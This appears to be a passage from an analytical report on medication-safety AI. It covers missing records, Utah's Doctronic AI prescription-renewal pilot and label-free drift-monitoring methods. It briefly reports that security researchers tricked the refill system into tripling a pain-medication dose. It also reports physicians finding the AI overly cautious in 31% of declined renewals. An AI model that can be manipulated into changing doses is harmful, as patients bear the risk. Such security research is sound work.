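| Less complete | Death | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| More complete | Heart attack or stroke | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| More complete | Major bleeding | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| More complete | Death | 0.848 | 0.849 |

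Scores for heart attack, stroke and bleeding fell once claims data added events at other hospitals. A likely reason is that patients who frequently visit the network have more diagnoses and more outcomes on record there, so a model can score well partly by predicting who comes back. Scores for death hardly changed, probably because the EHR captured at least 79% of deaths.

The models for patients with more complete records also did better on the full set of outcomes. Kar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the completeness of the records, but the two groups contained different patients, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

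The missing outcomes also make the predicted risk too low. Among patients with less complete records in the second network, 4.5% had a major bleed within a year according to the EHR, compared with 18.7% according to the combined data. A model calibrated to the EHR would therefore predict about a quarter of the true risk.

When a patient's care is split between providers, each provider's records can lack both a drug needed to trigger an interaction alert and the harm that follows. A patient who gets warfarin from one provider and an interacting antibiotic from another may trigger no alert at either. If the patient then bleeds and goes to a third provider, neither of the first two will have a record of the bleed.

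## Renewing prescriptions by AI without the full medical record

In Utah, an AI service from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions using a pharmacy fill record and the patient's answers, without needing access to the patient's doctors' records. Doctronic's system runs on a large language model, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive rules while a company tests a new product. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, though Deseret News (2026) reports that the service had gone live in December.

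### From request to renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a selfie, a photo ID and a confirmation that the patient is in Utah.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks the name against the patient's identity.
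3. Doctronic looks up the patient's fill record in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
4. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about symptoms, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
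5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human at any point, pharmacists can refer a renewal back to a physician, and each drug can be renewed only a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician. The chatbot's question about laboratory tests is a weak substitute for the results, because a patient can truthfully answer that they had a blood test last month without knowing that it showed failing kidneys.

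The original formulary has 192 entries, from allergy pills and vitamin D to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. It has no controlled substances.

Under the original agreement, physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy (phase one). They would review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they reached the pharmacy (phase two), then a monthly sample of 5–10% (phase three). Under a later change described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it moves to phase two. Without this change, 250 renewals mostly for blood-pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

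The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its 12-month term ran to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

### What a fill record leaves out

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that every refill requires a new assessment of side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the program already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That reply applies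 only to phase one, and it depends on the physician having enough information to catch the AI's mistakes.

On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) issued a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's EHR. It lists what an EHR may show and a fill record doesn't:

| Information in the EHR | Why it could change a renewal |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Kidney function has fallen in a patient on metformin |
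| Blood pressure and heart rate | A blood-pressure drug now lowers the pressure too far |
| New diagnoses | A patient on an antidepressant has bipolar disorder, or a patient is pregnant |
| Allergies and reactions | The patient reacted badly to a single dose |
| Visit notes and discharge summaries | A hospital stopped the drug, but the old prescription is still active |
| Doctors' concerns | A doctor suspects that the patient isn't taking the drug or is passing it on |

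A 70-year-old man's creatinine might rise from 1.2 to 2.4 mg/dL after his last metformin prescription. Under the 2021 kidney-function equation, his eGFR would fall from 65 to 28, and the US label rules out metformin below 30. His fill record would still show regular pickups of the same drug at the same dose, as it would if his kidneys were healthy.

### The state's case for accepting less information

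The office argues that ordinary renewals often lack full records too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can use their own records to dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

These comparisons are imperfect. The office acknowledges that there is little national data on how closely doctors review each renewal. A doctor working through a queue of renewals can usually open the practice's chart, even if they often don't. An emergency refill keeps a patient supplied until someone reaches the prescriber, whereas a Doctronic renewal replaces the prescriber's decision.

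The office itself concedes that emergency doctors can examine the patient and a pharmacist may know them, but a text conversation offers neither safeguard. Missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, because whether a dose is still right depends on how kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed since the last visit.

The office's stronger argument is about access. It cites one estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so many would have no EHR to retrieve. It also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of this problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Someone who runs out of a heart drug while waiting for an appointment can be harmed even if nobody made a prescribing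 error. But the deaths have many causes, and the pilot has not yet been shown to prevent any deaths.

The office set out three options:

| Option | What it would require |
|---|---|
| A: Hard requirement | Doctronic can renew only if it retrieves the patient's EHR from another provider or the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment |
| B: Encouragement (recommended) | Doctronic recommends one of these steps on the first or second visit, and records the reason if the patient declines |
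| C: No change | No new condition |

Even Option A would not guarantee that anyone sees a laboratory result. A patient could satisfy it with a telehealth appointment, after which Doctronic would start its own record. Unless the doctor ordered tests or obtained old results, that record would contain little more than what the patient could tell the doctor.

The office recommends Option B partly because it would show why patients decline to share their records. The office's main safety argument is that Option A would add little, because the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which recent test results matter most.

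### The drugs that stayed on the list

The memorandum describes the formulary as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list attached to the agreement doesn't fit that description:

| Drug on the original list | Test results relevant to a renewal |
|---|---|
| Metformin (diabetes) | Creatinine |
| Levothyroxine (underactive thyroid) | Thyroid-stimulating hormone |
| Spironolactone (heart failure, high blood pressure) | Potassium, creatinine |
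| Sacubitril-valsartan (heart failure) | Potassium, creatinine |
| Apixaban (blood clots, stroke prevention) | Creatinine |
| Chlorthalidone (high blood pressure) | Sodium, potassium, creatinine |

The correct apixaban dose can depend on a single creatinine result. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the US label halves the dose if at least two of three conditions hold: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. An 82-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg should therefore take 5 mg twice a day while her creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL, and 2.5 mg twice a day if it rises to 1.6. The AI can't change her dose, so it should then send her to a physician, but it can't identify the need for a referral without the creatinine result.

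After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed extra safeguards in the same memorandum:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove them from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain bleed, new painkillers or aspirin, and surgery or other procedures; any "yes" goes to a physician. Limit the first fill to 30 days, require a physician visit with a kidney check at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that, and release the drug only with current laboratory results on file |
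| Steroids such as prednisone | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone | Require a basic blood chemistry panel on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

These proposals weaken the office's own argument. A fill record isn't enough for apixaban if Doctronic must have current laboratory results before a pharmacy can receive the renewal. For the three blood thinners, the office is in effect proposing a hard requirement for part of the EHR.

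The same reasoning applies to drugs without a specific safeguard. Ticagrelor, also on the original list, prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel. Hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide and torsemide can disturb sodium and potassium, as chlorthalidone can. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists contract changes that include removing flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, but none of the other drug safeguards.

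Leaving out the riskiest drugs therefore reduces the danger but doesn't answer the objection. The objection is weak for much of the list, though. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, considers most of the 190 drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. A creatinine result would hardly ever change a decision about allergy pills or glaucoma drops. A requirement that varied by drug would suit the list better than any of the three options. Under that rule, Doctronic would need recent results to renew spironolactone or apixaban, but a patient without a regular doctor could still renew the eye drops.

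### Rules that depend on missing facts

In August 2026, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues noted in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials don't show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They concluded that "[r]ules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The state and the company say that every renewal includes safety checks. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that the AI must verify the drug, screen for side effects and interactions, and refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the system checks all drug-drug interactions each time. These checks can work well on facts that the patient or the pharmacy supplies. If the patient mentions a new painkiller, the software can check whether it interacts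 with their blood thinner. But a missing potassium result doesn't conflict with anything, so a rule that flags conflicting information won't catch it.

A safer system would stop when required information is missing, as an ordinary dosing calculator does. It would list the facts required for each drug, set a maximum age for each result, and send the case to a physician if anything were missing or too old. The drawback is that there would be more referrals, mostly for patients without a regular doctor.

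Doctors also worry about changes that no one has yet recorded. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. Other experts in the report, which ABC News republished as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but don't oppose it. The report describes an oversight board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since formed a working group with the medical board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

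The pilot may also leave gaps in other providers' records. The agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to create, keep and provide a patient's medical record. The patient's next doctor may see from the fill record that a pharmacy dispensed the drug, but not what the patient told the chatbot about dizziness or a missed blood test.

### Results from January to September 2026

On October 22, the Utah public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most about a quarter. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If the physicians reviewed only renewals that the AI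 had completed, those 13 would be at least 2.2% of the completed renewals.

Doctronic publicly reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Fierce Healthcare gives the details behind the agreement figure for the first five months:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Of these, first physician agreed | 91% |
| Of these, first or second physician agreed | 97% |
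| Cases in which the AI did not recommend renewal | 28% |
| Of these, physician agreed | 69% |
| Of these, physician found the AI overly cautious | 31% |

The 72% probably covers only requests that reached a recommendation. If the AI completed only a quarter of all requests, the 72% can't be a share of the total unless the AI's performance changed sharply after May.

The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians thought the existing information was enough. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed that request, and in about two thirds of these cases decided that no more information was needed. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved, but the 97% figure doesn't account for that.

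The company treats the 31% as room to approve more renewals. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" in response. Tuning would be reasonable if the reviewers had full records. If they didn't, some of the referrals they called overly cautious may have been right for reasons nobody in the process could see, and tuning would remove those referrals.

### Why agreement can't reveal what both sides missed

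Reviewing physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement therefore shows whether the AI used that information as a doctor would, but not whether it had gathered enough.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients ask an AI chatbot to renew metformin, and 40 of them have kidney function too poor to take it safely. Ten of the 40 know this and tell the chatbot. It refers those ten to a physician and recommends renewal for the other 990, including the 30 remaining patients with poor kidney function.

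| What the reviewers see | Decisions they agree with | Unsafe renewals they find |
|---|---|---|
| The chat and the fill record | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 0 |
| The same, plus creatinine results | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 30 |

The AI makes the same 30 errors in both rows. A second or third reviewer with the same partial record wouldn't find them either. The State of Utah reported in slides for the medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. For the same reason, that finding is only modestly reassuring.

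Experienced physicians sometimes notice that something is missing. Their requests for more information may be the most useful safety signal in the pilot, but most of them are left out of the 97% figure. Reviewers could obtain the missing results for a random sample of these requests and count how often those results change the decision.

The lack of reported adverse events is also weak evidence of safety. If a patient on spironolactone goes to a hospital with dangerously high potassium, Doctronic may never learn of it. The hospital records that Kar and colleagues studied missed most major bleeds in the same way.

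Option B could provide a better test if Doctronic recorded the AI's decision both before and after receiving the EHR a patient agreed to share. The share of decisions that changed would measure how often the missing information mattered. Patients who share their records probably differ from those who can't, so the result wouldn't apply directly to people without a regular doctor. Meanwhile, ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures for the state, according to Nonalgorithmic.

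### Testing the language model itself

Doctronic's evidence from before the pilot comes from urgent care, which mostly involves new, short-term problems. In a study the company released in July 2025, its AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. A state spokesperson later told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, which appears to refer to the same study. In its own memorandum, the state warns against treating urgent care as equivalent to managing a chronic disease.

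A direct test would start with complete records of patients whose correct renewal decision is known. Researchers would remove one fact at a time, such as an allergy, a creatinine result or a current drug, and count how often the model asks for it, refers the patient or recommends renewal anyway. The test should include cases where the missing fact doesn't matter, since otherwise a model that referred everyone would score perfectly. It should also include patients who answer "I don't know", because few people know their potassium level. The benchmarks in Utah's agreement cover approval rates, agreement with physicians, referrals, technical success, speed and patient satisfaction, but not how the model handles missing facts.

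Wrong information in the conversation is a related risk. Security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They said the flaws persisted after they alerted the company. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responds on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops block controlled substances. Limits on drugs and doses are safer in ordinary software outside the language model, where nothing the patient types can change them.

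A model may also miss interactions with drugs that reached the market after its training data end. The formulary consists mostly of long-established medicines, but patients may take other drugs too. Someone renewing simvastatin might have started a drug too new to be in the training data, or one whose label gained a new warning last month. The agreement provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines, which could help if they are added to the interaction check quickly. The check should also refer the patient to a physician whenever it can't find one of their drugs in a current database, so that it doesn't treat an unknown drug as safe.

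## Detecting degradation before outcomes are known

Hospitals often learn late, or never, that a dose was wrong or an interaction was missed. A drug level result can take a day, a bleed may happen months later, and the hospital may never hear of the bleed if another hospital treats the patient. Label-free monitoring checks a model in use without knowing the true outcomes, using only the information the hospital has on the day of the prescription. It is much better at showing that something has changed than at showing whether the model has become less accurate.

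### What a hospital can watch from the first day

| What to watch | Example of a warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average creatinine drops 12% in a week | New laboratory test |
| Missing values | The share of patients without a weight rises from 5% to 40% | More online visits |
| Unmapped drug codes | Orders contain a code that the software can't match to a drug | New drug or renumbered code |
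| Model outputs | The average recommended dose rises by a fifth | Different patients, or a fault in an input |
| Alert counts | An alert that fired 80 times a month stops | Changed code, rule or clinic |
| Clinicians' responses | Pharmacists reject twice as many recommended doses | Worse recommendations, or new staff |

Unmapped codes are the easiest of these to act on, because each one is an error that someone can look up and fix. A weekly list of newly used codes might also have exposed the renumbered amiodarone code within days. Missing-value rates are harder to interpret. In the earlier kidney-testing example, the two hospitals had identical rates, although their untested patients were very different.

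*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a two-site simulation that tracked inputs, predictions and how often clinicians agreed with the AI. Agreement can be measured immediately, but, as in Utah's renewal pilot, it can't reveal a fact that neither the clinician nor the software has.

### Counting alerts

A working alert fires at a fairly steady rate as long as the clinic sees similar patients. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, used this to look for broken rules at Oregon Health & Science University. They examined five years of alert counts for 226 rules, all written by the university's staff. The study left out the drug-drug interaction checks, which came from an outside vendor.

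One researcher looked at a graph of each rule's history and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. The team then searched edit records and work logs and questioned the staff responsible. Four of the 21 were real malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unresolved.

Neither the analysts nor the users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert sent doctors who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin to a form that recorded who was managing the treatment. It fired when a doctor selected a placeholder entry for the drug. In mid-2015, routine maintenance of the formulary list replaced the placeholder with the actual drug entry, which the rule didn't check for. The alert went from firing about 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than ten.

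Another alert reminded staff at a blood cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped firing after March 2014 because the clinic's department code was no longer active. The other two malfunctions were a flu vaccine reminder that nobody switched on for two winters and a heart disease alert that began firing twice as often after an edit that should have made it fire less. The staff could not explain the increase.

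At the confirmed rate, a hospital with 200 rules would have about 1.2 malfunctions a year. If the nine unresolved cases were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four. Kassakian and colleagues could not resolve those cases partly because each edit had overwritten the previous version of the rule, and some of the changes were years old. A hospital that checked its counts every week could ask staff about a change while they still remembered it.

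### Control charts

The researchers also tested whether a control chart could replace visual review. A control chart for counts has a center line at the average count, c, and limits at

c ± 3√c

If alerts occur independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the monthly count is the square root of the average count, c. For an alert that averages 80 a month, limits set three standard deviations from the average are about 53 and 107, so a month with nine alerts is far outside them. The researchers also flagged a rule if two of three consecutive points were more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, if eight in a row were on the same side of the average, or if six in a row steadily rose or fell. These tests can catch a slow decline that stays within the outer limits for months.

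Control charts suited only 154 of the 226 rules, because the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. The charts flagged 62 of the 154, including 18 of the 19 that the researcher had picked out by eye. The paper reports a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, both measured against the researcher's judgment, but most of the rules picked out by eye were not confirmed malfunctions. Nobody investigated the 44 rules that only the charts flagged, so the share of chart alarms that reflected real malfunctions is unknown.

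The collapse of the enoxaparin alert triggered only the tests for consecutive points, not the three-standard-deviation limit. A likely reason is that the researchers calculated the limits from the whole period, which the faulty months widened. A hospital can avoid this by calculating the limits only from months in which it has checked that the alert works.

### The population stability index

For inputs such as kidney function, a common measure of change is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. The hospital sorts patients into categories and compares each category's share of the old data with its share of the new:

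index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as stable, and one above 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose the share of patients with severe kidney impairment doubles from 10% to 20%:

| Category | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Severe impairment | (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10) | 0.069 |
| All other patients | (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 / 0.90) | 0.012 |
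| Total | | 0.081 |

The index is only 0.08, below the warning level. But if a dosing formula overdoses every patient with severe impairment, overdoses have risen from 100 to 200 per 1,000 patients.

A harmless change can produce a much higher value. If a schedule change raises a clinic's share of morning appointments from 50% to 70%, the index is 0.17, although appointment time has no effect on the right dose. Because the size of a shift doesn't indicate its clinical importance, a hospital should set a lower warning level for inputs that strongly affect the dose, and could ignore some of the others.

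The index also depends on how patients are grouped. If moderate and severe impairment share a category, the index is zero even when severe impairment rises from 10% to 20% and moderate impairment falls from 30% to 20%. With many categories and few patients, the index can be high even when the patient population hasn't changed. If the hospital sorts 50 new patients into ten categories of equal expected size, chance alone typically produces an index close to 0.2.

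### Testing whether new patients differ from old ones

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes the chi-square test as simple and fast for categories such as sex, hospital unit or diagnosis code. The test's result depends heavily on the number of patients. With 1,000 earlier and 1,000 new patients, a rise in severe impairment from 10% to 20% is very strong evidence of a change. With 50 in each group, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

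Testing one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine. A ward might have the same mix of ages and the same mix of weights as before, but its oldest patients might now be its lightest. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a similarity score, k, which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

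If records have an average similarity of 0.6 both within each group and between the groups, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.6) = 0. If the similarity between the groups drops to 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.4) = 0.4. To test whether a value could be due to chance, a program pools all the records, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates MMD and repeats this many times. If four of 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.

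Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, then test it on records it has not seen. If the groups don't differ, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. The classifier can also show which inputs distinguish the new records, but a trivial difference, such as a renumbered code, can be enough for it to separate the groups perfectly. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) cites a comparison of detection methods on models that grade diabetic eye disease. A classifier and a test on the models' outputs both detected the shifts, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was less accurate.

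### Shifts at seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried label-free monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients from general medicine wards. Their model used 91 inputs to predict death in hospital within two weeks. They applied MMD to the model's outputs, not its inputs, and tracked changes in 14-day windows.

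At one hospital, the method detected shifts in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests, which are blood tests for heart failure and blood clots. AUROC fell by 0.12 in patients with respiratory diseases, and the BNP shift lowered it by 0.26 in patients with diseases of the nervous system. A change in how often doctors order a test is a missingness shift, and a similar change in creatinine testing could affect a dosing model that uses creatinine.

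Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift, perhaps because the model gave troponin little weight. But a new creatinine test would change the doses from a formula that uses creatinine directly, so new laboratory tests aren't safe in general.

A long time window can also dilute a short disruption so much that it goes undetected. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used 14-day windows.

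### Why an alarm doesn't establish harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) distinguished detecting a change from showing that it does harm, using two models that read chest X-rays. They altered the models' internal descriptions of the images in six ways that mathematically could not change the predictions under study. A monitor of the internal descriptions raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did. When they distorted the images themselves, for example by blurring them, the alarm rate was 97% for the first monitor and 52% for the second.

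A change in a field that a dosing formula doesn't use can't affect the doses it recommends. But it would be a mistake to monitor only those doses. If a hospital starts using a new form of dialysis that the formula has no field for, the formula will keep recommending the same doses even though patients on the new dialysis need different ones.

Running many tests at once makes false alarms almost certain. A hospital that tests 100 inputs every week at the usual 5% significance level should expect five false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. If the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

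The standard correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each input needs a p-value below 0.0005. This makes real shifts harder to detect. With 150 old and 150 new patients, the doubling of severe kidney impairment has a p-value of about 0.015, which is significant for a single test but not for one of 100. A single MMD test on all the inputs avoids the problem, but it doesn't show which input changed. Testing only the few inputs that strongly affect the dose is often the better compromise.

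### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Shift tests do not measure how accurate the model now is. One way to estimate its accuracy is to average the probabilities it assigns to its chosen answers. If the average is 85% and the probabilities are well calibrated, about 85% of those answers should be right.

Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first correct their probabilities using old data with known outcomes. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If the two raw scores in a yes-or-no task differ by 3, setting T to 2 lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 82%. Developers can choose T so that the average confidence on the old data equals the known accuracy.

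*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two simpler variants. Difference of confidences assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If a model was 90% accurate on old data and its average confidence drops from 93% to 85% on new data, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Average thresholded confidence counts every answer above a chosen confidence level as right and the rest as wrong.

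Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present a more elaborate method called MOVAL. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate a confidence score for each prediction.
2. Using old data with known outcomes, adjust the scores separately for each possible answer until the estimated performance matches the true performance.
3. Apply the same adjustments to new data and calculate the estimates.

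The separate adjustments matter when one answer is rare, as dangerous interactions are. Models trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common answer and underconfident about the rare one, so a single T can't correct both. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because if 2% of drug pairs are dangerous, a model that labels every pair safe is 98% accurate.

Calibrated probabilities can be used to estimate how many events a model will catch before outcomes are known. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 patients as likely to bleed, with an average probability of 60%, and gives the other 950 an average of 2%. The expected number of bleeds is 30 among the flagged patients and 19 among the rest, so the model should catch about 30 of 49 bleeds, or 61%.

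Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on ordinary photographs and medical images in 6,572 settings. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced the error in estimated performance by 43% in real-world classification tasks, and by more than half in tasks where a model outlines structures in an image. They did not test it on medication records. MOVAL assumes that the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy, learned on old data, still holds for new data. This assumption can fail badly in dosing, as with the unreliable intervals of Maurel and colleagues' tacrolimus model.

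### Disagreement between models that fit the same data

Several models can fit the training data equally well and still differ on new patients. Suppose every patient over 80 in the training data also had poor kidney function. One model might use age to lower their doses and another might use kidney function, and both would give the right doses for all of these patients. If the hospital then admits healthy 85-year-olds, the two models will recommend different doses, and at least one must be wrong.

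Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into an alarm called D3M:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each patient, not just one. The average is the model's official prediction.
2. Draw a random group of old patients that the network was not trained on. Sample many alternative sets of predictions for the group, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the official predictions.
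3. Repeat step 2 many times to learn the normal range of this maximum.
4. Calculate the maximum for a group of new patients, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the values in the normal range.

The hospital doesn't need to keep the training data for the last step, which helps protect patients' privacy. The result is a warning and doesn't show how accurate the model is.

One test used a heart disease dataset in which the model was known to be less accurate on patients from other hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm when given different numbers of new patients. Each method had a target false-alarm rate of 10%, so an alarm rate near 10% is no better than chance.

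| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M (disagreement) | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Detectron (disagreement, with retraining) | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| MMD with a learned similarity score | 9% | 12% | 27% |

D3M did best with ten patients, but its results varied widely between training runs, which may be why its score dropped at 20. The classifier did best with 50. Every shift in this test was harmful, so the test can't show whether the classifier would also have raised alarms about harmless changes.

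Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it on later data, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test group, its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods detected the shift.

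D3M assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Its mathematical support is also weaker than the paper suggests, so the case for it rests on its test results. The proof that more disagreement means lower accuracy requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new patient mixes, but for any two fixed models, the rate can rise by at most that distance. For example, if severe kidney impairment goes from 10% to 20% of patients and nothing else changes, the distance is 10 percentage points. Disagreement can then rise by at most 10 points, but the proof requires a rise of at least 20.

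### Two hospitals that look identical

Suppose two hospitals use the vancomycin model from the earlier infusion example for patients with identical records, and every patient again receives 1,440 mg a day. The patients at Hospital B clear the drug faster for a reason missing from their records.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded age, weight and creatinine | Same | Same |
| Model's confidence, and disagreement with other models | Same | Same |
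| Predicted drug level | 20 mg/L | 20 mg/L |
| True clearance | 3 L/h | 4.5 L/h |
| True drug level | 20 mg/L | 13.3 mg/L |
| Prediction error | 0% | +50% |

A label-free method can use only the first three rows, so it must give the same estimate for both hospitals. An error estimate of 25% would be off by 25 percentage points at each, and any other estimate would be further off at one of them. More patients or a better algorithm would not help, because the hospitals differ in P(Y | X) and the method can use only P(X) and the model.

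Label-free estimates therefore need an assumption about what has changed, and a wrong assumption can make them worse than no estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity fell either because customers listened less or because a simulated database fault replaced half the activity records with zeros.

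The table compares two estimators by their average error in the estimated F1 score, where 0 is perfect. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, and assumes the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which assumes only the recording has changed.

| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
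|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well only when its assumption was right. When both things changed, assuming the score had stayed the same was more accurate than using either estimator.

A hospital faces the same ambiguity if the share of patients with a blood thinner on their medication list drops from 10% to 5%. Doctors may be prescribing fewer blood thinners, or a pharmacy feed may have failed. Staff can't tell which from the lists alone, but they can check a log of which feeds arrived. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing a known fault on old data with known outcomes. If the feed failed for half of the patients, engineers could delete its entries for a random half of the patients in the old data and count how many more interactions the alerts miss.

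That approach would not help Hospital B, where every feed works and every entry is correct. Only a measured drug level would show that its patients need a higher dose.

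## Detecting degradation from drug levels and patient outcomes

At Hospital B in the last example, a few blood tests would be enough to show the problem that label-free monitoring could not detect, because measured drug levels would be lower than predicted in patient after patient. A hospital can check a dosing model this way within days.

An interaction alert is much harder to check because the harm it warns of is rare, often goes unrecorded, and doesn't happen if the alert works.

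### How many levels or patients are enough

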